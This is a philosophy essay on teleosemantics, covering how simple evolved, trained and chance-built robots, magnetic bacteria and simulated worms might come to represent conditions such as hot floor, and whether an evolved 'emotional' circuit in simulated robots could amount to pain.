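Ryder allows that we can still talk *as if* Swampman had thoughts. Swampman's brain happens to contain an accurate model of Davidson's house, so we can predict that he will find the front door. But this kind of content is only a convenience. If somebody moved Davidson to a slightly different planet, many of his judgements would be false. If they moved Swampman there, we would have no reason to call his judgements false rather than take them to be about his new home.

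The same test gives different results for the robots. Suppose somebody moves all four to an arena where dark floor is always cool. On Millikan's theory, the harm signals of the evolved, trained and copied robots are false every time. If the chance robot has never been on a floor before, its signal isn't false and only makes the robot waste energy.

Ryder's argument depends on his account of how the brain learns, which neuroscientists may reject. And the example of Davidson's mother does little to show that Swampman can't represent an edge or a colour, since representing these doesn't require acquaintance with a particular person.

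### Replacing history with dispositions

Some philosophers still base content on function but define function without history. Timothy Schroeder thinks functions come from regulation, in which a system uses feedback to bring something closer to a goal state. On his view, a mental state represents what the system regulates it to correspond to. None of the four robots' signals would represent anything by this standard, because nothing in the robots checks the signal against the heat of the floor. For Nanay, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. If we replace fitness with distance covered, all four signals represent hot floor, since carrying information about heat would help each robot go further.

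Hundertmark (2023) argues in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics* that theories of this kind face a dilemma. They rely on *dispositions*, which are facts about what something would do in certain conditions. If these depend on the creature's actual body and surroundings, content is too easily lost. On Schroeder's theory, a blindfold would remove the content of a person's visual states, because the brain could no longer correct them. On Nanay's theory, an animal's states would lose their content if an injury stopped it from doing anything to increase its fitness. If the heaters in the robots' arena were turned off, information about heat would stop being useful, and the harm signal would have no content until they were turned back on.

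The natural repair is to ask what would happen in *standard* conditions. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble because it would dissolve in standard conditions, which don't include the wrapping. For the evolved robot, it is standard for the heaters to be on because they were on while its ancestors evolved. Hundertmark argues that standard conditions for a mind are those in which everything works as designed, and that design is a matter of history. The theory therefore still depends on the past.

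A defender could try to define standard conditions by what is usual for robots of the same type. This would group the chance robot with three machines it has had no contact with, and it is unclear why resembling them should give its signal a meaning. Hundertmark considers an appeal to types the most promising reply, but doubts that it would satisfy people who rejected historical accounts of function because of Swampman.

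*Rethinking Functions* (2024) describes a related dispute about the theory that a part has a function if it regularly contributes to an organism's goals. Hundertmark and his co-authors object that "regularly" is unclear. The function of sperm is to fertilize an egg, though very few do. Heat from the brain sometimes helps keep an animal warm, but that isn't the brain's function. They argue that a history of selection separates the two cases.

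### The first creature with a signal

Papineau admits that actual Swampmen would be a serious problem for teleosemantics. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that there have been creatures like Swampman in the relevant respect:

1. Creatures that can represent evolved from creatures that couldn't.
2. So at some point a mutation gave one creature, C1, a new inner state that came on when something important was nearby and made C1 respond in a useful way.
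3. C1's offspring inherited the state and behaved just as C1 did.
4. According to teleosemantics, the state had content in the offspring, because selection had favoured it in C1, but it had none in C1.
5. So teleosemanticists must deny content to a real creature that behaved exactly like others that had it.

Peters anticipates the objection that evolution is gradual. He answers that some state must have been the first to count as a representation, however small the steps. He also suggests that the argument would work for one individual before and after learning, and says the individual would be physically identical at both times. That last claim seems wrong, because learning changed the trained robot's weight from 0 to 4 and its chance of reversing from 50% to 98%.

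In artificial evolution, the computer's log makes it easy to find C1, the first robot whose mutated weight made it more likely to back away from hot floor. That robot did well and left copies. But it isn't clear why it would be absurd to say that its signal meant nothing while its descendants' signals meant *hot floor*. Swampman is disturbing because he talks and writes, and seems to have a rich mental life. A robot with one lucky connection doesn't prompt the same reaction, and neither does a very simple animal.

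Peters's argument is stronger as a question about explanation. If correct representation explains why the offspring succeed, it is odd that the same explanation isn't available for C1's success. Shea's theory reduces this difference between C1 and its offspring. The state would gain a function in C1 itself once it had helped C1 survive, so only its earliest uses would lack content.

### Demski's version

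In *Teleosemantics!*, Abram Demski, who writes about AI safety, generalizes the theory by proposing that a symbol means whatever it has been optimized to reflect accurately. This explains why a map is about a territory and not the reverse. Each carries information about the other, but people adjust the map to fit the territory.

In the trained robot, however, the penalties never made the signal more accurate. The signal came on over dark floor from the beginning, and training changed only how the robot responded. Demski's definition, read strictly, therefore gives the signal no content from training, but Millikan's theory does give it content, because the signal's consumer benefited from heat being there.

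Demski claimed that his version of teleosemantics could allow Swampman to have meaningful thoughts, and a commenter, James Diacoumis, objected that nothing had ever optimized those thoughts. Demski replied in *Teleosemantics & Swampman* by distinguishing two senses of "optimized". Something is *historically* optimized if a process such as evolution or learning shaped it. It is *structurally* optimized if we can predict its features well by assuming that it serves a purpose. Swampman is optimized only in the structural sense.

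Demski leaves open the choice between the structural and historical senses. The structural sense gives Swampman's thoughts meaning, but it also seems to give meaning to coincidences. Somewhere in the universe, gas particles may briefly form the pattern "1+1=2", and the pattern would have to mean that one and one make two. Under the historical sense, the gas pattern has no meaning, but neither do Swampman's first thoughts. Demski adds that Swampman's brain would soon start to optimize his thoughts, whereas the gas would drift apart.

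Diacoumis thinks we can distinguish Swampman from the gas without appealing to history. Swampman has parts that produce signals and parts that use them, and the gas doesn't. He admits that, on this view, when a signal has several users, there may be no definite answer about which one it is for.

The chance robot shows another problem with the structural sense. It has a producer and a consumer, so Diacoumis could allow its signal to mean something. But we still predict its movements best by assuming that it avoids *dark* floor. If content depends on the best prediction, the signal means *dark floor* in all four robots, even if heat did the damage in a robot's evolutionary history.

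### What an engineer needs to know

An engineer with a complete circuit diagram could predict what all four robots will do without knowing which robot has which history. If she switched on their learning circuits, they would still change in the same way, as long as they met the same patches and made the same random choices. Their histories affect what they do next only through the parts they have now.

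She rarely understands a large neural network this completely, even if she can read every weight. When she doesn't, its history is useful evidence. If she knows that a robot learned in an arena where every hot patch was dark, she can expect it to drive onto hot pale floor, even if she has never tested it there. Trott makes a similar case for studying how training shapes language models in *How a model got its weights*. She could make no such prediction from the chance robot's history, so she would have to rely on tests or the circuit itself.

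History also matters if she wants to build a different robot. Shea distinguishes explaining *how* a system produces an outcome from explaining *why* it has parts suited to producing it. The first requires only the system's present parts and their relations to the world. An engineer who knows that heat raised the trained robot's weight can change what the next robot learns by repainting the floor or moving the heaters. She could not change the chance robot's design this way, because the arena had no part in producing it.

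## Evolved steering networks and bacteria: how simple a representing system can be

A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick, but few people would say that anything in the knee represents the doctor's hammer. The one-sensor robot's link is hardly more complicated. If a reflex has no content, the harm signal means neither *dark floor* nor *hot floor*, and philosophers who argue for either meaning are wrong. The same doubt applies to some very simple organisms.

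### Bacteria with built-in compasses

The marine bacteria that troubled Dretske use *magnetosomes* to steer away from harmful oxygen. These magnetic crystals align the whole cell with the earth's magnetic field, like a compass needle. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down towards the north, so bacteria that follow it north swim away from the oxygen near the surface.

According to de Souza Filho, in *A Dual Proposal of Minimal Conditions for Intentionality*, teleosemantics sets two conditions for a sensory state to represent something. The behaviour it triggers must have a biological function, and the system producing that behaviour must use the state as a stand-in for some outside condition. Bacteria that use internal magnets to swim along the Earth's magnetic field seem to meet both. This behaviour spread because it took earlier bacteria to safer water, and the alignment of the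 magnets determines which way a bacterium swims. On Millikan's theory, the alignment therefore represents the direction of safe water, and it is false when a nearby bar magnet turns the bacterium the wrong way. Millikan accepts this result and calls such bacteria humble limiting cases of intentionality.

It is less obvious that a bacterium has a producer and a consumer. The magnets turn the cell by physical force, and would turn a dead cell too. The cell's whip-like tail keeps pushing whichever way the cell faces. A follower of Millikan can answer that the tail is still a consumer, because its pushing helps only if the magnets have pointed the cell towards safe water. The one-sensor robot is a clearer case, since its signal makes the motor do something it would not otherwise do.

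### The complaint that teleosemantics is too liberal

Many philosophers think a theory sets the standard for representation too low if it implies that bacteria represent things. Jerry Fodor made this complaint about paramecia, single-celled creatures that swim away from light. Kim Sterelny asked whether saliva would represent food. Saliva is the easiest case to exclude because it helps digest food but doesn't guide another part of the body towards it, whereas a paramecium's response to light does guide its movement.

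Tyler Burge, in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), and William Ramsey, in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), argue that a state has to do more than play a useful part in behaviour to count as a representation. Burge separates biological explanations, which mention what an organism's senses register and what its parts are for, from psychological explanations, which depend on whether a state is accurate. The objection is that saying a bacterium's state represents something adds nothing to saying it was selected to respond to that thing. Some bacteria evolved magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field because lining up took them to safer water. This explains why they have magnets, where they usually swim, and why a bar magnet can kill them. Adding that the alignment is false near the bar magnet doesn't seem to explain anything more.

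De Souza Filho doubts that intuition can settle the matter, since people's intuitions about such cases differ. He proposes to count a state as a representation only if doing so explains something that we could not explain otherwise, and he suggests that success is such a thing. A wiring diagram of the one-sensor robot traces the path from dim light to reverse gear, but the same diagram would be correct if the heaters were off, so it doesn't show whether reversing achieved anything. To explain the robot's success, we have to mention a result, such as keeping the wheels intact, and the outside condition under which reversing brings it about.

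This shows that a wiring diagram leaves something out, but Burge and Ramsey can also include the heaters, the wheels and the history of selection in their explanation. They can say that reversing saved the wheels because the floor was hot, which explains a success without claiming that anything represented the heat.

De Souza Filho thinks that success isn't enough, and that the sensory system must also have a *constancy mechanism*, which produces the same state whenever the same outside feature is present, even when the stimuli reaching the senses differ. For example, a white shirt looks white indoors and outdoors, although it sends far more light to the eye outdoors.

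The one-sensor robot has no such mechanism. Suppose pale floor reflects 80% of the light, dark floor reflects 10%, and the signal comes on when the sensor receives fewer than 30 units. Under a lamp that delivers 100 units, the sensor receives 80 from pale floor and 10 from dark floor, so the signal comes on only over dark floor. If the lamp fades to 30 units, pale floor reflects only 24, and the signal comes on everywhere. A second sensor pointed at the lamp would solve the problem, because the circuit could divide the floor reading by the lamp reading, which gives 0.8 for pale floor and 0.1 for dark floor at either brightness.

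By de Souza Filho's standard, the robot would begin to represent when it gained the second sensor. There is a good reason to draw the line there, because the improved signal tracks the floor itself and not just the amount of light reaching the sensor. But adding one sensor and a division is a small change to make the whole difference between representing and not representing. The critic can also repeat the objection, since selection could favour a circuit for responding to dark floor under any lamp.

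### Steering with one sensor

Mandik, Collins and Vereschagin, in *Evolving artificial minds and brains*, look for the simplest behaviour that we cannot explain well without representations. Roboticists such as Rodney Brooks had used simple creatures to argue that intelligence doesn't need representations. Mandik and colleagues think that even a worm looking for food needs them.

Food dissolving in water creates a chemical *gradient*, with higher concentrations closer to the food. A creature with a sensor on each side can steer by comparing the two. If the right sensor is more active, the muscles on the right contract more and turn the head to the right. When the creature faces the food, the two sensors are equally active and it swims straight. The same arrangement would let it steer towards a light.

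A creature with one sensor cannot do this. Suppose a worm swimming towards food gets readings of 40, 41 and 42, and a worm swimming away gets 42, 41 and 40. When the reading is 41, the first worm should carry on and the second should turn round, but their sensors are in the same state. A network that responds only to the present reading must treat them alike, so a worm's network needs some trace of the previous reading to steer correctly.

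Mandik and colleagues compare this to walking in thick fog. A person can see how dense the fog is, but not in which direction it thins. If it is thinner than it was a minute ago, it makes sense to keep walking the same way. Noticing the change requires both a perception of the fog now and a memory of how dense it was before.

The creature needs memory here because it has to steer. Woodlice gather in damp places partly by slowing down where it is damp, which requires no memory. The one-sensor robot needs none either, since it only has to back off a patch it has already reached.

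### The worms that evolved

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, seems to steer with effectively one sensor. It has a pair of chemical sensors in its head and another in its tail, but it can find food without the tail pair. The head sensors are too close together to detect a useful difference in chemical concentration. In a laboratory dish, the worm also crawls on its side, with one head sensor above the other, so neither is nearer to the food.

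Thomas Ferrée and Shawn Lockery had already tuned a model network of five neurons to steer a simulated worm in this way. They then worked out a formula for what the network did:

turning rate = b + c₀C + c₁(dC/dt) + c₂(d²C/dt²) + …

C is the concentration at the sensor, dC/dt is how fast it is changing, and the other letters are constants. When Ferrée and Lockery kept only b and the term for C, the worm swam in circles around its starting point. When they added the term for dC/dt, it found the food, and it still did when they removed the term for C. So finding the food depends on whether the concentration is rising or falling.

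Mandik and colleagues point out that the formula doesn't show how neurons obtain the rate of change. They suspected *recurrent* connections, which carry signals back to earlier neurons, so that activity from a moment ago mixes with what the sensor is detecting now. To test this, they evolved simulated worms with three kinds of steering network:

- recurrent networks with a sensor
- recurrent networks without a sensor, which they called blind
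- networks with a sensor whose signals travelled only forwards

The recurrent steering network had one sensor, three intermediate neurons and one output neuron, with every neuron connected to every other. A separate circuit made the worm swim. The experimenters designed the bodies and network layouts, and only the connection strengths could evolve. As with the one-sensor robot, the fitness function rewarded the distance covered over a lifetime. Worms that found food gained energy, lived longer and swam further.

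The experimenters evolved four populations of each kind for 240 million steps of the program. The worms with both a sensor and recurrent connections evolved to swim up the gradient and stay near its peak, much as real worms do. The blind worms evolved to swim fast but ate only what they bumped into. The worms with forward-only networks gained nothing from having a sensor.

There were only four populations of each kind, but the comparison is well chosen. The blind worms also had recurrent connections, so these connections alone did not produce the benefit. Mandik and colleagues infer from the worms' performance that the recurrent signals worked as a memory, but they don't report what those signals carried. Still, the forward-only worms failed just where we would expect from the argument about the reading of 41.

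### Carrying information and mirroring structure

Mandik and colleagues identify three kinds of representation in the successful worms. The sensor's activity represents the present concentration, the recurrent signal represents the past concentration, and the output neuron's activity is a command that represents how far a muscle should contract.

The first is that evolved representations must carry information about what they represent. The blind worms had no information about the present concentration, the forward-only worms had no usable information about the past, and neither group could find the food by steering.

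The second is that carrying this information requires an *isomorphism*, a one-to-one matching between two sets that preserves the relations within each. The heights of mercury in a thermometer match temperatures in this way, because a higher column goes with a higher temperature. In the worm, higher sensor activity goes with a higher concentration. Mandik and colleagues argue that evolution could hardly produce the information without the matching. If one level of activity can stand for one concentration, a slightly higher level can stand for a slightly higher concentration.

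The second argument is less secure than the first. Some sensory neurons respond most strongly to a middle value and less to values above or below it. Their activity carries information, even though the same level of activity can result from either a low value or a high one. Mandik and colleagues could reply that several such neurons together preserve the order of the values. But in a very simple system, the requirement to preserve structure becomes trivial. The one-sensor robot's signal is either on or off, and matching "on" with dark floor and "off" with pale floor preserves hardly any structure, because it distinguishes the two floors without ranking them.

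Their account also has trouble with error. Since they identify a representation's content with the thing it represents, they say that a representation of something that doesn't exist has no content. On this view, the robot's heat signal would have no content on a cool patch, whereas it should be false there. Teleosemantics can allow for error. Selection kept the worms' recurrent connections because comparing past and present concentrations led earlier worms to food, so a recurrent signal can have the function of matching the past concentration even when it fails to match it.

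### Measuring what the senses leave out

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2013), in *The Evolution of Representation in Simple Cognitive Networks*, propose a number for how much a network represents. They exclude anything that the sensors already show. A camera's memory matches the scene in front of it perfectly, but it only copies what came through the lens. Their measure, R, is the information that a network's internal states add about its surroundings once we know the state of its sensors:

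R = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M)

E is the state of the environment, S the state of the sensors, and M the state of the rest of the network. H is uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the environment that remains when we know only S, and the second is what remains when we know both S and M.

Marstaller and colleagues tested whether R rises as networks evolve by having simulated agents play a game. A block falls diagonally through a world 20 squares wide and 20 high, and an agent at the bottom has to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. The agent has four upward-pointing sensors with a gap in the middle. The sensors can show eight patterns, only three of which identify the block's size with certainty. The agent also has to determine the block's direction, which takes at least two time steps.

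The experimenters evolved two kinds of network, each with four sensor nodes, two motor nodes and ten internal ones. One kind was a neural network whose wiring could evolve. The other, which they call a *Markov brain*, connected the nodes with simple logical rules. They ran 200 populations of each kind for 10,000 generations. R rose in both kinds as the agents got better at the game, and it rose further in the Markov brains. Of the 200 Markov brain runs, 18 produced a network that made the right decision in all 80 starting positions. The best neural networks made the right decision in 77.

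The internal states carried more information about the world two steps earlier than about the present, as one would expect if the agents were remembering where a block had been. As the Markov brains improved, their latest sensor readings predicted their next movements less well, and more of their behavior depended on their internal states.

But a high R didn't always go with a high score. At the end of the runs, Markov brains with a higher R tended to do better (a correlation of 0.55), while neural networks showed no significant relationship (−0.10). Marstaller and colleagues suggest that memories were harder to form in their neural networks. R also calls for caution because it includes information that the network doesn't use. If the harm signal in the one-sensor robot took a moment to switch off, it would briefly carry information about the floor that the robot had just left. This delay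 alone would give the robot an R above zero.

### Where the one-sensor robot stands

If its circuit responds instantly, the one-sensor robot has an R of zero, because what its sensor detects determines whether its signal is on. It therefore scores no higher than the camera, even though its link, unlike the camera's memory chip, has a selected function.

A memory would change this. Suppose that 99% of the dark patches in one half of the arena are hot, but only 1% in the other half. Each half has the same number of dark patches, and the robot stays in one half for long periods. Even briefly touching a hot patch drains a little energy, so the robot can record whether the last dark patch was hot. Without this record, the next dark patch has a 50% chance of being hot. With it, the chance is about 98% if the last one was hot and 2% if it wasn't. The record removes 86% of the original one bit of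 uncertainty, so the robot's R about heat on dark patches is 0.86.

Using the record would save the robot energy. As before, reversing saves 10 units on a hot patch and wastes 1 on a cool one. Over 100 dark patches, always reversing saves 450 units, while reversing only when the last patch was hot saves about 489. Selection could therefore favour a connection from the record to the motor. The robot would then have an internal state that helps it distinguish hot dark floor from cool dark floor, which its light sensor cannot do.

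Now suppose the proportions are 95% and 5%. The record still carries 0.55 bits about heat, but after a cool patch the chance that the next one is hot is 9.5%. Reversing is the better choice whenever this chance is above one in eleven, or about 9.1%, so the robot should reverse on every dark patch and ignore its record. R would be well above zero, yet selection would not favour using the record, and on a teleosemantic theory the record would not represent heat.

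In *Basic emotions and adaptation* (2017), Pacella, Ponticorvo and colleagues gave simulated robots a similar record of harm. The robots had to keep or discard objects that all looked alike, and a wrong choice brought an electric shock that shortened their lives. Special input units recorded the outcomes of earlier choices. With or without recurrent connections, the robots evolved to sample their surroundings and then switch to a different pattern of behaviour. Unlike Mandik's worms, which had to keep their own record of the past, these robots received one through their inputs.

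Giving the harm signal several uses would also help. A light sensor, a thermometer and a smoke detector might all switch the signal on, and the signal might make the robot reverse, slow down, avoid the place later and warn other robots. Connecting each sensor directly to each response would take 12 links, but connecting them through the signal would take seven. The three sensors all detect signs of heat, and the four responses are all useful when the floor is hot. "The signal means hot floor" summarizes this. Burge and Ramsey could still replace it with a longer account of selected responses, but they would have to mention the heat in every part of that account.

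The table compares the robot with three possible improvements to it and with the other cases, assuming that the improvements evolved.

| System | Selected to guide behaviour | Constancy mechanism | Memory that adds to the senses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic bacterium | yes | no | no |
| One-sensor robot | yes | no | no |
| Robot with a sensor facing the lamp | yes | yes | no |
| Robot that remembers the last patch | yes | no | yes |
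| Robot with three sensors and four responses | yes | partly | no |
| Worm with recurrent connections | yes | unclear | yes |

The proposed conditions do not form a single scale, since a robot can gain either constancy or memory without the other. This makes it hard to treat any one condition as the point where representation begins. A more sophisticated system seems to differ from a reflex more in how much it can do with its signals.

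### Whether a response can be true

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin agree with teleosemanticists that selection can give simple creatures states that keep track of things in the world, guide responses to them and sometimes fail. But they deny that these states are true or false. On their view, the signal steers the robot away from hot floor without representing the floor as hot. They think content that can be true or false depends on social practices, such as making claims, and they call the difficulty of explaining it in natural terms the hard problem of content.

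Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that this objection combines two demands: a state with content must be capable of being true or false, and it must represent its object under a particular description. They argue that teleosemantics meets the first and doesn't have to meet the second.

Hutto and Myin assume that teleosemanticists start with a correlation, like the one between smoke and fire, and add a function. Mann and Pain agree that this might not be enough for truth, and say the theories of Neander and Dretske may be open to the objection. But Millikan starts from what the consumer of a signal needs, not from a correlation. Those needs settle which state of the world the signal is supposed to match, and a signal that doesn't match is false.

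This allows a signal to be true by accident. Suppose oil covers the robot's sensor as the robot crosses a hot, pale patch. The oil triggers the signal, and the robot backs away unharmed. The signal is true because the floor is hot, even though the heat did not trigger it.

Hutto and Myin could reply that Millikan has described success and failure, but failure isn't the same as falsehood. A heart that stops pumping has failed, but nobody would call it false. Unlike the heart, the harm signal can fail while every part of the robot works perfectly. This happens on a cool dark patch, because the floor isn't the way it would have to be for reversing to help. If that isn't falsehood, critics need to explain what is missing. Mann and Pain make the same complaint about Burge and the philosopher Michael Rescorla, who both think that truth requires something more but don't specify what it is.

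The philosopher John Haugeland imagined a species of bird that evolved to avoid yellow butterflies because most of the poisonous butterflies around it are yellow. A pattern of red and green stripes also triggers the birds' yellow-detector, although butterflies with this pattern are generally edible. Since every normal bird responds this way, Haugeland thought that biology gives us no basis for saying that the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow. For that, the birds would also need a commitment to treating objects as things that behave consistently. Mann and Pain answer that such a commitment might itself be a matter of function. Millikan can answer more directly that the signal means *poisonous*, because avoiding butterflies helped the birds when the butterflies were poisonous, and so the whole species is wrong about the edible ones. Neander cannot give this answer because she bases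 the signal's meaning on what the detector responds to.

The second demand comes from cases like this one. Fred is only mildly interested when he reads that Mark Twain has died, but he is upset when he later hears that his neighbour Sam Clemens has died. Twain and Clemens are the same man, so the two beliefs are true in the same circumstances. Many philosophers conclude that the beliefs differ in content, because they present the man in different ways. Hutto and Myin argue that a history of selection can't account for this difference, since selection acts on things and not on descriptions of them.

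Mann and Pain reply that the difference need not be in content. On Millikan's account, Fred has two mental files for one man without knowing it. The news about Twain goes into one file, and Fred's affection for his neighbour is in the other. A robot could have the same problem if its light sensor and thermometer switched on separate signals for hot floor, and only one signal was connected to the motor. Both signals would mean the same thing, but only one would make the robot reverse. Not all teleosemanticists take this approach, and Neander wanted her theory to meet the second demand too.

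### Where the first consumer came from

Even if simple signals can be true, teleosemanticists still have to answer the objection in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* that they take for granted systems that already use content. The paper anticipates the reply that every explanation has to take something for granted. Geneticists once took genes for granted and left others to explain their chemistry. It argues that this did no harm because geneticists were trying to explain inheritance, not genes. Starting with content-using systems to explain the origin of content is more like using genetic copying to explain the first thing that ever copied itself. If earlier ancestors also used content, appealing to them only moves the problem back.

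The argument depends on what it means for a state to guide behaviour. According to the paper, if selection has favoured a system's states for guiding behaviour, the system already "uses them as guiding representations". If guiding only means causing useful movements, a system can do it by chance before any of its states has content, but if it means more than that, a teleosemanticist can deny that the theory starts from guiding in this stronger sense.

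The block-catching game shows how the useful kind of guiding can evolve. Acerbi and Parisi wired their pain unit to the network in advance, but Marstaller and colleagues started with random genomes and let the wiring evolve. In the successful Markov brains, internal nodes came to hold information about where a block had been, and other nodes used it. We can describe every step in terms of logical rules, caught blocks and copied genomes, without assuming that anything in the first networks had content.

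The paper's reply could be that these networks still don't represent in its sense, which requires that a mistake count as a failure within the system's own organization, not just in an observer's judgement. An agent that misses a small block can't register that it has missed. But this standard is stricter than the one teleosemanticists set for simple signals, and is much like Bickhard's demand that a system be able to discover its own errors. Explaining how simple signals came to have content doesn't require explaining how creatures came to notice their mistakes.

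## Robots with an evolved emotional circuit: from meaning harm to feeling pain

The one-sensor robot never has to choose between needs, but an injured animal often has to choose between resting to heal and looking for food. In *Robots that have emotions* (2010), Parisi and Petrosino evolved simulated robots that faced such choices, and gave some of them an extra "emotional" circuit. The philosopher Simon van Rysewyk claims that activity in this circuit is pain. Teleosemantics by itself doesn't imply that a signal about harm hurts, so his claim needs a further argument.

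### Eating or resting

Parisi and Petrosino set robots five tasks, each pairing finding food with a second need: drinking, escaping a predator, finding a mate, looking after offspring, or resting while the body was damaged. A small neural network with evolved connection strengths controlled each robot's two wheels.

In some populations, the network also had one or two "emotional units". Parisi (2011) explains in *The other half of the embodied mind* that, unlike an ordinary unit, an emotional unit stays off until its input passes a threshold and can stay on after the input has stopped. Both the threshold and the duration evolve. The unit sends its activity either to the network's middle layer or directly to the units that drive the wheels.

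When a predator appeared, robots with the circuit immediately stopped looking for food and fled. Robots without it were slower to change course and died sooner. It probably helped that the circuit stayed on, since the robots could see only what was in front of them and would lose sight of a predator as they turned away.

In the damage task, the robots lived for up to 10,000 time steps in a square world with four patches of food. Damage occurred at random and varied in severity and duration. A pain sensor measured the severity as a number from 0 to 1 and sent this number to the emotional unit. Robots that kept moving while damaged lost fitness in proportion to the severity.

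Robots with the circuit scored higher than robots without it in this task and the other four. When the circuit was connected directly to the wheel units, robots that were both very hungry and badly damaged stood still. They moved only when the damage was slight, at a speed that depended on the distance to the food.

These results show that the circuit helped, but not which of its features mattered. Adding a circuit also makes a network larger, so a comparison with a population given the same number of ordinary extra units would show whether the threshold and the lasting activity were responsible.

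A threshold is useful because a robot shouldn't go hungry to avoid slight damage. Suppose a robot gains 0.1 points from food with each step it moves, but loses points equal to half its pain sensor's reading. At a reading of 0.1, it loses 0.05 points and should keep feeding. At 0.8, it loses 0.4 points and should rest. The best threshold is 0.2, where the gain and loss are equal.

By Millikan's procedure, the emotional unit's activity would then mean something like *too badly damaged to keep feeding*, because standing still helped earlier robots when they were in that condition. The signal would be false if the unit came on at a reading of 0.1. The penalty apparently depended on the damage itself, so the signal also avoids the problem with Acerbi and Parisi's pain unit, which represented only its own occurrence. There is therefore a good case that the emotional unit's activity is about harm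 to the robot's body.

### From a role to a feeling

Parisi says that the robots' emotions are really "felt" because they have a functional role in behaviour. This tells us how he uses the word, but most people mean more by it. Van Rysewyk offers an argument:

1. What makes a state pain for a robot is that it has the functional role of pain in that robot.
2. In these robots, the state with that role is activity in the emotional circuit.
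3. So pain in these robots is the same type of state as activity in the emotional circuit.

A state's *functional role* consists of its typical causes and effects. Injury causes pain, and pain distracts people, changes what they prefer and makes them want the pain to stop. The robots' circuit plays only part of this role. Damage switches it on and it overrides the search for food, but the robots have no desire for the activity in the circuit to stop.

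Van Rysewyk's own case against behaviourism raises a more serious difficulty. He points out that a robot could behave as if it were in pain without feeling any, but a robot could also have the circuit without feeling any. He describes the state that plays the role of pain as having a felt quality. If that quality is part of the role, the second premise needs evidence that the circuit's activity is felt, which a higher fitness score doesn't provide. If it isn't part of the role, the first premise assumes that the right causes and effects are enough for pain, which critics deny.

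Van Rysewyk also argues that identifying pain with a physical state best explains the correlations that neuroscientists find. Someone who stubs a toe feels a quick, precisely located pain and then a slower, vaguer one, carried by different nerve fibres. Pressure on the nerve can block only the first, while a low dose of local anaesthetic blocks the fibres that carry the second. These correlations support the identity theory in people because people can report what they feel. The robots give no reports, so there is no correlation between feeling and circuit activity to explain.

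*Could Robots Feel Pain?* connects this gap to what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain why any physical process comes with experience. An engineer can program a robot to show emotion without knowing whether it feels any.

### Pain as a report about the body

*Representationalism*, the view that what an experience is like depends on what it represents, is one way to explain feeling by content. The philosopher Michael Tye holds that pain represents a disturbance in the body, usually damage. Dretske also explained what experience is like by its content, and traced the content of the senses to their biological functions. On a teleosemantic version, pain represents damage because evolution gave the pain system the function of detecting it, and how pain feels is part of that content.

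A state can represent harm without hurting. Otherwise, the one-sensor robot would be in pain on every dark patch. Martínez (2010), in *Imperative Content and the Painfulness of Pain*, sets out the conditions that Tye once added. The content must be *poised* (available for forming beliefs and desires), *abstract* (not involving particular objects) and *nonconceptual* (possible for a creature that lacks the corresponding concepts). For example, a baby can be in pain without having the concept of damage.

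The one-sensor robot fails because it has no beliefs or desires for the signal to influence. Its signal also has the wrong content for pain. *Dark floor* and *hot floor* are about the robot's surroundings, so the signal is more like seeing a hot stove than being burned by one. The emotional circuit does represent the robot's body, but it isn't poised to influence beliefs or desires either, unless hunger counts as a desire. Dretske's version would exclude both robots because he thought experiences supply information to a system that forms beliefs.

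It remains unclear why being available to beliefs should turn a content into a feeling. A representationalist can answer that conscious states are generally available to beliefs. But if an engineer gave the robot a memory and a planning program that both used the harm signal, many people would still doubt that the robot felt anything.

Another problem is that people often feel pain when doctors can find no injury. If pain represents damage, these pains seem to be false. *Disclaiming Anti-Representationalism about Pain* (Campos and De Luca-Noronha, 2026) defends the weaker view that pain represents only that something in the body has become an actual or potential threat. On this view, when a spinal injury causes pain in the leg, the pain correctly represents that something is wrong but misrepresents where. Some headaches that once seemed to have no cause may come from irritation at the joints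 between the bones of the skull.

Campos and De Luca-Noronha also count faults in the brain's regulation of pain as disturbances that pain can represent. This goes too far, because it counts some false alarms as true. If a fault in a smoke alarm sets it off, the alarm doesn't correctly report a fire, and it doesn't report its own fault either. A follower of Millikan doesn't need this extension, because pain can have the content *damage* even if it is often false, just as most of Papineau's eagle calls could be false.

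A pain can be false and still hurt. The philosopher Ned Block observes that we don't accept that there are pain hallucinations, in which someone seems to be in pain but isn't. Tye replies that "pain" can refer either to the experience or to what the experience represents. Someone whose back hurts after it has healed has a real experience that misrepresents the back.

### Pain as a command

Damage doesn't always feel bad. In studies that Martínez cites, a low dose of morphine reduced the unpleasantness of pain, while a higher dose was needed to reduce the sensation itself. Tye explains the unpleasantness by saying that pain has a second content, namely that the damage is *bad*.

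Martínez thinks this doesn't work on a teleosemantic theory. Detecting damage helped our ancestors when the damage was likely to harm them, so any state that represents damage should also represent it as harmful. But explaining the morphine studies requires a state that can represent damage without representing it as harmful. His argument works best against theories that include the conditions of past success in a state's content. Neander could say that the state represents damage alone, and that the harmfulness of damage only explains why detecting it was useful.

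Martínez proposes that the unpleasantness comes from a command instead of a second description. The philosopher Colin Klein also treats pain as a command, a view called *imperativism*. On Klein's view, the pain of a sprained ankle is a command to protect the ankle, for example by keeping weight off it. Commands are neither true nor false, which explains why a pain without damage doesn't seem like a hallucination. Pain in an amputated hand is a command to protect something that is no longer there, so the person can't obey it, but it isn't false.

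Imperativism fits well with Millikan's view that simple signals both describe and direct. But on that view the harm signal already directs the one-sensor robot to reverse, so imperativism needs further conditions. Martínez presents his proposal as an addition to Tye's theory, so the command would still have to be poised. Its content matters too, because "reverse now" is about the wheels' next movement, whereas the command in pain is to protect part of the body. People can also disobey that command, as when someone runs on a sprained ankle to escape a fire, but the one-sensor robot has no competing motive to make it disobey.

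The robots with the emotional circuit come closer, because the circuit directs them to rest their damaged bodies and this competes with hunger. They lack the wider mental life that could make the command poised. Even if they had it, critics would ask why a command should hurt, since a satnav gives commands without causing suffering.

### Reflexes and the evidence for pain

In *Could a robot feel pain?*, Sharkey (2024) argues that robots so far have only something like nociception, which is a reflex. In people, nociception and pain can each occur without the other. Wounded soldiers sometimes feel no pain until they are safe, and people can feel pain in a limb they have lost. So a robot arm's withdrawal from a collision gives us no reason to think the arm is in pain.

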